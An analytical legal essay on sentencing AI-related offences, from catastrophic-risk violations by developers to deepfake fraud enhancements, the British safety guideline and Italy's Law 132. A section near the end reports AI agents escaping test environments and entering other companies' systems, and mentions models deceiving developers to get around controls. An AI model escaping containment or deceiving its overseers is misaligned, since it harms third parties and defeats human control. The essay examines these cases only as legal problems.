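Some people want a catastrophe and are willing to die for it. Someone using an AI model to help make a biological weapon may expect to be among the victims, or may value the result more than freedom. The most that many countries can threaten is life imprisonment, which means little to a person who doesn't plan to survive. A company too poor to pay for the disaster it causes is also hard to deter, but courts can at least reach its managers and property before a disaster happens.

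Prison can still stop a determined attacker by keeping him locked up. Polinsky and Shavell show that if this were the state's only aim, it should hold a person for as long as the expected harm from releasing him exceeds the cost of imprisoning him. Suppose a year in prison costs $50,000, and a man would have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage if he were free. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so the state would keep him in prison, possibly for life.

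As Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge, the same reasoning could justify locking him up before he has committed any crime. Limiting punishment to what a person deserves rules that out. It would also be impractical, because nobody can tell a one-in-10,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk by looking at a person. Deterrence is more useful against the people whose help he needs, because they usually expect to be alive and employed next year. They include a supplier who skips a required check on an order of dangerous material, or an executive who hides a test result showing what a model can do.

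## Grading violations that create risk but cause no harm

An executive who hides a dangerous test result may never hurt anyone, because deaths usually require someone to misuse the model and succeed. Most companies that break a catastrophic-risk rule will therefore cause no catastrophe. But if the law penalised violations only after a catastrophe, it would be too late to save the victims, and the company responsible probably couldn't pay for the damage.

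Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given US lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model before its release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. A company that released a blocked model anyway would need to face some penalty, and a court might have to set that penalty even though no one had been hurt.

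A violation that creates catastrophic risk but causes no harm is hard to rank beside a sexual deepfake or a pensioner scam. Von Hirsch and Jareborg's living-standard method grades a crime by what a typical victim suffers over a year, and the typical violation of a catastrophic-risk rule has no victim. If a court instead grades the violation by the disaster it could have caused, almost any breach looks worse than murder.

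### Four kinds of breach

Catastrophic-risk violations also vary widely. The table shows four ways the frontier developer in the earlier example could break the rules after its tests show that its new model gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon.

| Breach | Example | How it adds to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Late filing | The company publishes an accurate safety report three weeks after the deadline | Outsiders have less time to react |
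| False statement about risk | It reports that the tests found nothing worrying | Outsiders don't know there is anything to react to |
| Failure to follow its own safety plan | It skips an outside review that its plan requires before release | Reviewers can't catch a problem the company missed |
| Knowing deployment | Executives release the model without safeguards, knowing what it can do | Attackers can use the model |

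California's SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty per violation for late filings, false statements and failures to follow a safety plan, and it doesn't make releasing a dangerous model an offence. To penalize such a release, the state would have to show that it broke the company's own plan or that the company lied about the risk. A company with a lax plan could therefore release the model lawfully, even though a company with a strict plan could be penalized for missing a single step.

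### Expected harm

An economist would probably rank these breaches by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Only the probability that the breach adds should count:

expected harm of a breach = (chance of disaster with the breach − chance without it) × size of the disaster

If a model has a 10 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster when the company does everything right, and an 11 in 10,000 chance when it skips the review, the skipped review adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk. The table below applies the formula to a disaster that would do $10 billion in damage. The probabilities are invented.

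| Breach | Added chance of disaster | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Late filing | 1 in 100 million | $100 |
| False statement about risk | 1 in 20,000 | $500,000 |
| Failure to follow its own safety plan | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 |
| Knowing deployment | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |

By these figures, the skipped review ranks slightly below the theft of $150,000 from a pensioner, and the false statement ranks well above it. The order of the four breaches doesn't depend on the size of the disaster, because the disaster is the same for all four. If the damage were $1 trillion, every figure would be a hundred times larger.

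Comparing the breaches with other offences is much less reliable. Suppose one expert thinks the knowing deployment adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and another thinks it adds 1 in 10 million. The expected harm is $10 million on the first estimate and $1,000 on the second, so the deployment is either far worse than the pensioner scam or about as bad as stealing a laptop.

Averaging the estimates doesn't solve this, because the result can depend entirely on the most alarmed expert. If 99 experts think the release adds no risk and one thinks it adds a 1 in 1,000 risk, the average is 1 in 100,000, which gives an expected harm of $100,000.

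The method fails for larger disasters. A disaster that killed everyone would cause about 8 billion deaths. If a late filing raised the probability of that disaster by one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight deaths, and the person who missed the deadline would rank as a worse offender than someone who had murdered seven people. If the increase were one in a trillion, the expected toll would be 0.008 deaths. No court could determine from evidence which of those probabilities is right.

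If a legislature told courts to ignore any probability of disaster below, say, one in a million, it would excuse a company that committed 10,000 breaches, each adding a risk of one in 2 million. Together, those breaches would add roughly a one in 200 chance of disaster.

Regulators can still sensibly use expected harm to decide which rules to write and which companies to inspect. If the estimate is wrong, the regulator wastes some money, whereas a court that used it to set a prison term would imprison someone for years based on an estimate nobody can check.

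### What makes a risk blameworthy

Blame depends on much more than the probability of harm, even when that probability is known exactly. A surgeon who performs an operation with a 5 percent chance of killing the patient usually deserves thanks. A man who fires a gun into the air over a crowd for fun commits a serious wrong, though the chance of killing anyone may be well under 1 percent. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues that a purely probabilistic idea of risk cannot account for most of the endangerment offences in American penal codes.

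Retributivists can draw instead on the ordinary legal idea of recklessness. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have used as a template, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.

The violator's awareness of the risk often matters most in grading these violations. An executive who read the test results and released the model anyway is more to blame than one whose staff never passed them on, although the danger to the public is the same. But a company could arrange for its executives never to see bad news. Congress anticipated this in the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution. Under the Act, a court deciding whether an individual knowingly endangered someone can consider only what that individual actually knew or believed, but prosecutors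 can prove that knowledge with evidence that the defendant took steps to avoid finding out.

Whether a risk is justified depends on what people get in return. A model that slightly helps a rare attacker may also help thousands of doctors, and a company could reasonably weigh that benefit against the risk. The company would have a much weaker case for dropping a safeguard to beat a competitor by a week. A false statement about risk is especially hard to justify, because it stops everyone else from judging whether the benefits are worth the risk.

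A court can observe whether a developer followed accepted practice. Expert witnesses may disagree by a factor of 10,000 about how much danger a skipped review added, but they can say whether other developers carry out such reviews. In a young industry, however, the developers themselves decide what the accepted practice is. If none of them tests for biological weapons, a company on trial for not testing has not departed from accepted practice. A regulator can fix this by publishing minimum standards.

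This approach accounts for the size of the possible disaster only by raising the standard of care. People expect more care at a nuclear reactor than in a bicycle shop, so the same lapse falls further below the standard at the reactor. The expected-harm formula instead multiplies by the size of the disaster, so its result can grow without limit.

A late filing is still an awkward case, because it may involve no awareness of danger and often involves no danger. Lawyers call this kind of offence abstract endangerment, meaning that the law prohibits a kind of conduct that is often dangerous, whether or not it was dangerous this time. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, think the state can have good reason to create safety regulations to prevent harm, and then to criminalise breaches because they are wrongful, even though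 they aren't always harmful. Someone who drives through a red light on an empty road breaks a rule that protects everyone and that other drivers put up with. This is wrong, but usually only a minor wrong, so a modest fine seems about right.

### Moral luck

Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models after skipping the same tests. A terrorist uses one model to kill 500 people, and nobody misuses the other. Most people would want to punish the first developer far more, although neither controlled what the terrorist did. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck.

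In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the American philosopher David Lewis imagines two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy. Both want to kill, both try equally hard, and neither has an excuse. If one hits and the other misses, courts will punish the killer much more severely. Lewis found it hard to see why, since they differ only in luck.

His best answer was that the law punishes by a kind of lottery. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2020), a set of course notes, lays out the argument. A man enters the lottery by firing a gun, and chance decides whether the bullet hits. He gets a heavy sentence if it does and a lighter one if it doesn't. On this view, the man who hits and the man who misses receive the same punishment in one sense, because both are exposed to the same risk of a heavy sentence.

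In Pomona College's *Punishment lottery*, a student objects that the loser still serves extra years that an equally guilty man does not. The lecturer answers that people who lose money in an ordinary lottery have no complaint, because they chose to buy a ticket. Lewis seems to have been undecided. It is also unclear whether such a lottery would reduce crime. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, it is an open empirical question whether a risk of severe punishment deters better than a more certain, moderate one, though Nagin's findings about certainty suggest that it doesn't.

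For catastrophic risks, the lottery has a practical problem that it doesn't have for shootings, because a company may not have enough assets to pay for the disaster it causes. Suppose 1,000 companies each commit a violation that adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster, and each company has $2 billion in assets. On average, one disaster follows. If the state penalises only the company that causes the disaster, it can collect at most $2 billion, so each company's expected penalty is at most $2 million, while the expected harm of each violation is $10 million. A regulator that found every violation and imposed a $10 million penalty each time would match the expected harm, and the companies could pay.

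Dee and Dum also differ from the companies in their intent. *Criminalizing Endangerment* (Duff 2005) distinguishes attacks on people's interests, such as shooting at someone to injure them, from endangerment, in which the offender creates a risk without aiming at the harm. Dum's failure hardly reduces his guilt, because he meant to kill. The companies did not want anyone to die, and the one whose model nobody misused at least got the result it hoped for.

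The distinction also helps in a case where grading by expected harm gives the wrong ranking. A man who uses an AI model in a hopeless attempt to make a biological weapon may create less danger than a careless developer. But he is trying to kill people, so a desert theorist can reasonably rank his offence as more serious.

Actual harm should probably still increase the penalty. Victims have a claim to acknowledgement, as von Hirsch argues, and a penalty that was the same whether 500 people died or nobody did would not acknowledge them. A court could base the penalty on the risk and then increase it if the harm occurs, by an amount that doesn't dwarf the original penalty.

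### The British health and safety guideline

Courts in England and Wales already sentence employers for putting people in danger. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone was hurt, because the offence is creating the risk. The Sentencing Council, which writes the sentencing guidelines there, issued the current guideline for organisations sentenced from February 2016. In its consultation, the Council noted criticism that earlier fines had been too low for the harm caused and the offender's culpability.

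The judge first assesses culpability. It is very high for a deliberate breach or flagrant disregard of the law, and high if an organisation fell far short of the proper standard, for example by ignoring employees' concerns or industry safeguards. It is medium if, for example, the organisation had a decent safety system but staff did not follow it properly. It is low if the organisation made significant efforts that proved inadequate, or if the failing was minor and isolated.

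Next, the judge decides how serious the risked harm was. Level A covers death and injuries that leave someone dependent on care for life, level B other lasting and substantial impairments, and level C everything else. The judge then combines the level with the likelihood of the harm to get a category from 1, the worst, to 4.

| Likelihood of harm | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 2 | 3 |
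| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The judge then considers moving up a category, or well up within the same one, if the breach exposed a number of people to the risk or was a significant cause of actual harm. Actual harm does not justify moving up a category if it was less serious than the harm risked. If a worker could have died but only broke a finger, the category already reflects the more serious risk.

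The category and the culpability level together determine the starting point for the fine. Each of four sizes of organisation has its own table. The one below is for large organisations, which have an annual turnover of at least £50 million.

| Culpability | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | £4 million | £2 million | £1 million | £500,000 |
| High | £2.4 million | £1.1 million | £540,000 | £240,000 |
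| Medium | £1.3 million | £600,000 | £300,000 | £130,000 |
| Low | £300,000 | £100,000 | £35,000 | £10,000 |

The judge then adjusts the fine within a range. Cutting costs at the expense of safety, concealing the breach and falsifying documents raise the fine, while reporting the breach voluntarily and having a good safety record lower it. The judge checks the result against the organisation's finances, normally adds any money it saved by breaking the rules, and considers the effect on staff and customers. The remaining steps cover discounts for assisting prosecutors and pleading guilty, compensation and orders to fix the problem, the total for multiple offences, and the judge's duty to give reasons.

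Suppose a court applied this guideline to the knowing deployment of a dangerous model. Culpability would be very high, the risked harm would be at level A, and its likelihood would presumably be low. That gives category 3 and a starting point of £1 million. Because the release exposed so many people, the judge might move up to category 2, where the starting point is £2 million.

Disagreement about probabilities matters much less here than under the expected-harm formula. For a large organisation with very high culpability, the starting point falls from £4 million to £1 million, a factor of four, if the likelihood of death is low rather than high. Within category 3, it falls from £1 million to £35,000, a factor of almost 29, if culpability is low rather than very high. An expert who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and one who puts it at 1 in 10 million would both call it low, so their disagreement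 might not affect the fine.

Luck also has a limited effect. When a death moves an organisation up one category, the starting point for its fine doubles. A death can also lead to a corporate manslaughter charge, which carries higher fines, but an organisation that avoided a death only by luck still pays a substantial amount.

The guideline's main weakness for AI is that its top harm level, A, goes no higher than death. A risk of killing one roofer and a risk of killing 50,000 people are assigned the same level, and the adjustment for the number exposed is too small to reflect the difference. A legislature that borrowed the method would need further levels above A, perhaps starting at SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. It would also need to say how much evidence is required before a risk counts, because otherwise a prosecutor could call any speculative route to extinction a "low" likelihood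 of the worst possible harm.

### Prison for risks in pollution and weapons law

A fine on a company doesn't show how long a prison sentence an executive might deserve for taking a risk. The Clean Water Act is a useful comparison because it covers breaches much like the four above and applies to responsible corporate officers personally. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Criminal Provisions of Water Pollution* lists these maximum prison terms for a first offence.

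| Clean Water Act offence | Maximum prison term | Nearest AI breach |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent violation of a permit | 1 year | Carelessly failing to follow a safety plan |
| False statement, or tampering with monitoring equipment | 2 years | False statement about risk |
| Knowing violation of a permit | 3 years | Deliberately ignoring a safety plan |
| Failure to report a spill immediately | 5 years | Failing to report a dangerous incident |
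| Knowing endangerment | 15 years | Knowing deployment |

A factory manager commits knowing endangerment by knowingly breaking the rules while aware that this puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. Knowing about the danger therefore makes the maximum penalty five times as high. Federal sentencing guidelines make a similar distinction. According to *Environmental crimes*, a legal review, the starting level is 8 for an ordinary toxic discharge and 24 for knowing endangerment. For a first offender, those levels correspond to 0 to 6 months and 51 to 63 months in prison, respectively.

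The five-year penalty for not reporting a spill is more than twice the maximum for a false statement. The higher penalty is justified because the spill has already happened and people downstream may be drinking the water. AI laws should likewise punish a late warning about an emergency more severely than a late routine report.

The word "imminent" would cause trouble in an AI statute because a person can misuse a model months after its release. A developer could know that it was creating a grave danger and still deny that the danger was imminent. Prosecutors also seem to use the existing offences rarely. At the latest count for fiscal year 2026, they had brought only 12 cases and won nine convictions across all the offences in this section of the U.S. Code.

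Penalties for work on weapons are much heavier. In each row below, the penalty applies even if nobody is hurt.

| Conduct | Prison term |
|---|---|
| Developing or possessing an atomic weapon | 25 years to life |
| Making or possessing smallpox virus | 25 years to life |
| Developing a biological agent for use as a weapon | Any term up to life |
| Handling nuclear material illegally when this is likely to cause death or serious damage | Up to 20 years |
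| Taking part in a terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme | Up to 20 years |
| Wilfully building or using a nuclear reactor without a licence | Up to 10 years |
| Possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification | Up to 10 years |
| Possessing a listed dangerous agent without registering | Up to 5 years |
| Knowingly and wilfully breaking a nuclear safety rule as an officer of a government contractor, when a nuclear incident would have followed | Up to 2 years |

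The probability of harm explains little of this range. A vial of smallpox in a locked freezer may be less likely to hurt anyone than a contractor's broken cooling system. The penalties differ mostly because of purpose and justification. When Congress set the 25-year minimum for smallpox, it found that private people and companies had "no legitimate reason" to have the virus without government authorisation. For other biological agents, the maximum penalty under federal law depends on whether the person wanted a weapon or just had no good reason to possess the agent. A scientist who has a good reason but fails to register faces five years.

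The two-year penalty for the contractor's officer, also in the U.S. Code, seems low beside the 15 years for a factory manager who knowingly endangers one worker. It is lower partly because the officer has to know about the broken rule but not about the danger, and because a "nuclear incident" can be fairly small. But an officer who did know that people could die would face the same two years under this provision. An AI law modeled on it would make the same mistake of not raising the penalty for someone who knew of the danger.

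### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much harsher approach in September 2026. Their bill, as summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. People who attempt to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, describes as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, so the details could differ.

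The bill's maximum prison sentence of 20 years is shorter than the U.S. Code's minimum of 25 years for unlawfully developing an atomic bomb. That minimum rises to 30 years for someone who also uses the bomb or threatens to. The sponsors say that 20 years is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but this is wrong for developing the weapon itself.

The 20-year figure does match some related offences. The U.S. Code sets that maximum for supporting a terrorist power's weapons programme, and for dangerous dealings in nuclear material if the offender doesn't cause a death in certain ways. The sponsors' comparison is therefore accurate for helping with a nuclear weapon or mishandling nuclear material, but it understates the penalty for building a weapon.

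That doesn't mean the bill should have a 25-year minimum. Someone who builds an atomic bomb knows what it is, but an engineer who worked on a prohibited AI model might sincerely believe it was legal. The sponsors define superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Many researchers would disagree about whether a given model meets the human-performance test. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model that its president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. General-purpose models also have many legitimate uses, whereas Congress found none for a private stock of smallpox.

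The bill's larger problem is that it sets the same maximum penalty for very different conduct. A company that secretly builds a system it believes could overthrow the government would face dissolution, and apparently so would a company that continues an ordinary training run during the pause. Nuclear law punishes the equivalent offences differently, with up to ten years in prison for running a reactor without a licence and at least 25 for an offence involving a nuclear bomb. Ten years for knowingly breaking the pause and 20 for knowingly building a banned system would follow nuclear law more closely.

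Dissolution also provides no marginal deterrence. Once a company has broken the pause, it already risks dissolution, so it has little to lose by going further. None of the nuclear provisions above requires a court to dissolve a company. A rival 2025 Senate bill would at least give a violator a reason to stop. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it sets a minimum fine of $1 million for each day a violation continues, though that minimum doesn't rise with the danger.

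### When AI agents leave a test environment

The sponsors justified their bill partly by recent events. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI systems escaped human control and entered other companies' systems. Some of these cases involved agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) that had left the developer's test environment.

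These cases fall between a completed wrong and a pure risk. Entering another organisation's computers is itself a harm, but the worse danger is what a more capable agent might do after escaping in the same way.

A human who did this would probably have committed a crime. The main American computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies only when a person intentionally or knowingly accesses a computer without permission. An AI agent is not a legal person, and an employee who started a test without expecting the agent to escape did not intend the intrusion. Prosecutors would have a better case against someone who saw what the agent was doing and let it continue.

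SB 53 might apply to a developer that failed to report an agent's escape from a test environment or broke its own safety plan. But most reportable incidents under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that escaped and hurt nobody might not meet that description. The ordinary 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time.

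Regulators are trying other laws. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission was looking into possible consumer protection violations. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the EU AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, a developer could face large fines for mistakes with a finished product but none under the Act for losing control of a more dangerous one during testing.

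The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might not cover an accidental escape either. Its sponsors describe penalties for people and companies that attempt to violate or circumvent the rules, and a developer whose containment failed was not attempting to do either. If the developer was already breaking the pause, its offence would be the development itself, whether or not an agent escaped.

The British guideline would handle these incidents better than any of the laws written for AI. A judge would ask how serious and how likely the possible harm was, and the minor damage that occurred would not limit the penalty. Culpability would depend on what the developer had reason to expect. A first escape that surprised the whole industry might count as low or medium culpability. The guideline lists failing to make appropriate changes after an earlier incident as an example of high culpability. A developer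 that let a second agent escape the same way would therefore face a starting fine roughly two to 24 times as large for the same category of harm.

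## Deciding whether the use of AI should raise a penalty

Most AI crimes have a close equivalent in older criminal law, though an AI agent's escape from a test does not. For example, people cheated pensioners by telephone long before anyone could clone a grandson's voice. To pass the parity test, a legislature that wants to punish the AI version more severely has to identify what AI added to the crime.

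A legislature can leave the existing offence unchanged, add a penalty enhancement (an increase based on how someone committed the offence), or create a new offence. The right choice depends on the role AI played in the crime.

| What AI did | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that mattered | A fraudster has a chatbot correct the spelling in a fake invoice | Existing offence, no increase |
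| Increased the harm | Voice cloning lets a scammer cheat 60 people instead of six | Existing offence if its penalty rises with the harm, otherwise an increase for the extra harm |
| Showed greater culpability | A scammer spends weeks training a model to imitate a widow's dead husband | An increase for planning and cruelty, with or without AI |
| Made the offender harder to catch | A scammer swaps his face on video calls so that victims can't identify him | A modest increase for deliberate concealment |
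| Produced a wrong the law doesn't cover | A man forges a nude image where the law covers only real photographs | New offence |

AI use by itself is weak evidence of culpability, and sometimes it suggests less culpability. Someone who forged a nude image by hand ten years ago had to work for hours and had plenty of time to reconsider, while a teenager with a "nudify" app can make one in a few seconds.

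A lower chance of detection is also hard to defend as a reason for a higher penalty if deterrence can't justify punishing offenders more than they deserve. A desert theorist could still accept a small increase for someone who chose a tool to frustrate an investigation, since that is a further wrong. The same argument doesn't apply to someone whose tool happened to leave few traces.

New offences should cover harmful conduct that existing law misses. In 2014, the highest court in Massachusetts held that the state's voyeurism law didn't cover a man who had tried to photograph up women's skirts on a Boston trolley, because the women were not nude or partly nude. The state enacted a new law within two days. Whiteman's *Upskirting BitCoin and Crime Oh My* finds that judges routinely refuse to convict when the plain meaning of an old statute doesn't fit new conduct, and urges legislatures to act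 instead of relying on the courts. Intimate-image laws that covered only real images left a similar gap for sexual deepfakes.

In 2019, criminals used an AI copy of a German executive's voice to take €220,000 from a British energy company. Eichner argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Weaponized Illusions* that American prosecutors can charge frauds like this as wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, so Congress doesn't need to create a new crime. Eichner still proposes a higher offence level for wire fraud that uses a deepfake. These positions are compatible, because an offence can cover the conduct and still carry the wrong penalty, but the higher offence level needs its own justification.

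The legal scholar Mailyn Fidler argues that laws that treat conduct differently because someone used technology "act as a cheat code for overcriminalization", according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard. This criticism is hard to answer in the case of the corrected invoice, but it has less force where the technology changes what happens to the victim. According to McCann's *Crime by Tech*, Fidler also places these laws within a broader law of criminal means, and the best-known criminal means is a gun.

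### The comparison with guns

Lisa Monaco, then the second most senior official at the U.S. Department of Justice, compared AI with firearms in a speech at Oxford in February 2024. Monaco said that guns lead to longer sentences because they make crimes more dangerous, and that AI can also make crimes more dangerous. Prosecutors would therefore seek stiffer sentences where AI had made an offence "significantly more dangerous". According to the Daily Journal's *Federal prosecutors to seek tougher penalties for AI-enabled crimes* (2024), Laurie Levenson, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, understood Monaco to mean that a device capable of severe harm can bring additional consequences, not that using AI was the same as using a gun.

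Five months later, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) asked the Sentencing Commission to consider an enhancement for defendants who used AI to commit an offence, prepare for it or try to avoid arrest. The Department argued that AI can make crimes easier to commit, increase the harm they do, and help offenders delay or avoid detection. The enhancement would apply to every kind of federal offence, whether or not the use of AI was sophisticated or took any skill. The Department didn't propose how many offence levels it should add.

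This request went well beyond Monaco's speech, which had addressed offences that AI made significantly more dangerous. The proposed enhancement had no such condition, so it would apply to a burglar who prepared for the offence by asking a chatbot when a shop closed.

The gun comparison doesn't support an enhancement that broad. A gun at a robbery can kill someone if anything goes wrong, so nearly every use of one adds danger. AI adds a great deal of danger to some crimes and none to others. The Department made much the same point about guns elsewhere in its letter, where it complained that the drug trafficking guideline gives the same increase for a firearm with six bullets as for one with a large magazine and a device that turns it into a machine gun. An enhancement that treated using AI to check spelling the same as using it to clone a voice would be even cruder.

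A better method is to check, for each offence, whether AI typically makes it worse in a way its penalty doesn't already reflect. The fraud guideline already accounts for the money and the number of victims, but the threats guideline hardly accounts for scale. It adds two levels for more than two threats, so a man who uses AI to send 3,000 different threats gets the same increase as one who writes three. An increase that grew with the number of threats would fix this, and it would apply equally to someone who typed all 3,000.

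### What the Sentencing Commission did

Federal judges can already increase a sentence for some uses of AI. If a fraud or tax offence involved "sophisticated means", the judge adds two offence levels, and raises the total to 12 if it is still lower. Level 12 carries a range of 10 to 16 months for a first offender. The conduct must be especially complex or intricate, such as hiding money through shell companies. The money laundering guideline has a similar increase without the minimum. Some people complained to the Sentencing Commission that courts were applying the increase to commonplace technology, while the Department of Justice wanted a single, broader version.

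In December 2025, the Commission published two options for the sophisticated means increase (Federal Register, 2025). One would have moved the increase into the part of the guidelines that applies to all offences. The other would have kept it in the five guidelines that have it now and updated the definition. Both defined sophisticated means as greater complexity than is typical for that kind of offence, which an offender might achieve "by using advanced or emerging technologies" in ways that ordinary users don't. Neither option named AI. The Sentencing Matters Substack's *The U.S. Sentencing Commission’s Proposed 2026 Guideline Amendments* describes the proposed definition as narrower than the existing one, but says courts might apply the increase more widely if it covered every offence.

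The most useful objection came from Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market law firm. Its *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) accepted a longer sentence where complexity increases the scale of a crime or makes it especially hard to detect, because such a fraud is different for victims and society. The firm rejected the reference to new technology, which it thought could one day lengthen the sentence of a fraudster who drove a newly fuel-efficient car. The firm argued that if the Commission had AI in mind, it should name AI and explain why AI makes the difference.

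The Commission adopted neither option in its April 2026 vote, Law360 reports, so the old definition still applies. A judge can treat voice cloning as sophisticated if it was especially complex, but no federal guideline adds offense levels simply because a defendant used AI. The priorities in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) don't mention AI or sophisticated means, but they include a general review of the guidelines that could cover either.

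In August 2026, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) voted to carry out an instruction from Congress under the SAFER SKIES Act. Law360 had described the Commission's earlier proposal as implementing mandatory penalty increases for all offences involving drones. So the Commission's inaction on AI doesn't reflect a rule against raising penalties because of the tool used. If Congress gave a similar instruction about AI, the Commission would have to follow it.

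### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in November 2025. It would raise maximum fines for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering to between $1 million and $2 million, and set maximum prison terms of 20 to 30 years for AI-assisted offences, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025). It would also make it a crime to use AI to impersonate federal officials.

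The bill would barely change prison terms for wire fraud, which already has maximums of 20 or 30 years. It would change fines more, but mainly for smaller frauds. Federal law generally caps an individual's fine for a felony at $250,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever is higher. In a 2020 fraud that Eichner describes, criminals cloned a company director's voice and persuaded a branch manager in Hong Kong to start transferring $35 million. If they had taken all of it, a court could already fine them up to $70 million. The bill would raise the limit for someone who stole $20,000, but that person is much less likely to be able to pay.

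The bill was still in the House Judiciary Committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Representative Vern Buchanan and Senator Tim Sheehy proposed a new offence instead. Their AI Fraud Accountability Act, introduced in the House in March 2026, would prohibit the digital impersonation of a real or imaginary person, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Wire fraud law already covers impersonation schemes aimed at getting money, even if nobody pays. A separate offence would add more where the main victim is the person being imitated, who may suffer damage to their reputation without losing money.

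### Italy's Law 132

Italy has gone further than the United States by using both enhancements and a new offence. Law 132, in force since 10 October 2025, created a deepfake offence with a prison term of one to five years. It applies to anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by spreading, without consent, AI-falsified images, video or voices that people could mistake for genuine. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, prosecutors usually need a complaint from the victim before they can act, but there are exceptions, including for minors and other vulnerable people.

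The offence covers more than sexual images. A forged recording of a manager insulting a customer could qualify, with the same one-year minimum sentence as a forged sex video. Italy also has an older offence of sharing real sexually explicit images without consent, punishable by one to six years in prison. The maximum is lower for forgeries, as it is for threats under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Law 132 also added a general aggravating circumstance, a fact that increases the penalty for an offence. It applies when AI was an insidious means of committing the offence, hindered the victim's or the authorities' ability to defend against it, or made its consequences worse. Under the ordinary Italian rule, such a circumstance raises the penalty by up to a third, so an offence with a three-year maximum could bring four years.

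These conditions make the Italian law much better than the enhancement the Department of Justice requested. The burglar who asked a chatbot about opening hours would get no increase, while a scammer who used a cloned voice to get past a family's precautions probably would. "Insidious" is still vague enough that a broad reading could cover almost any convincing fake, and courts have had little time to define it.

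For a few offences, the Italian legislature dropped the conditions and made AI use enough to raise the penalty. Deceiving people to interfere with their political rights, including voting, normally brings one to five years in prison, but two to six if the deception uses AI. Spreading false information to move the price of unlisted securities normally brings one to five years, but two to seven if done with AI. Market manipulation with AI also brings two to seven years, plus a fine of €25,000 to €6 million.

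These increases are harder to defend. When the offence involves unlisted securities, a trader who posts one false rumour written by a chatbot faces a two-year minimum, while a trader who writes a more damaging rumour by hand faces one year. The legislature may have assumed that AI usually makes market rumours and political lies more dangerous. That may well be true on average, but the general circumstance already lets a judge increase the penalty when AI does make the offence more dangerous.

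Italian law limits double counting, or increasing a penalty twice for the same fact. A general aggravating circumstance doesn't apply if the fact is already an element of the offence or the subject of a special increase. Someone convicted of the deepfake offence therefore can't have a third added to their sentence for using AI to make the deepfake.

### One fraud, several increases

The American guidelines have no equivalent general rule. Separate increases within a guideline usually add together, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission notes in its 2026 amendments. This can exaggerate the seriousness of an AI fraud, because one fact about the technology can count toward several increases.

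Suppose a scammer with no criminal record clones the voices of 60 pensioners' grandchildren and takes $6,000 from each pensioner, for a total of $360,000. None of the victims suffers serious financial hardship. The table shows how his recommended sentence grows under the guidelines in force since November 2026. It assumes that the judge considers the cloning sophisticated and that the Department of Justice has obtained a two-level AI enhancement. It leaves out other adjustments, such as those for vulnerable victims or a guilty plea.

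| Step | Levels added | Total level | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | Starts at 7 | 7 | 0–6 |
| Loss above $350,000 | 12 | 19 | 30–37 |
| Ten or more victims | 2 | 21 | 37–46 |
| Sophisticated means | 2 | 23 | 46–57 |
| AI use (hypothetical) | 2 | 25 | 57–71 |

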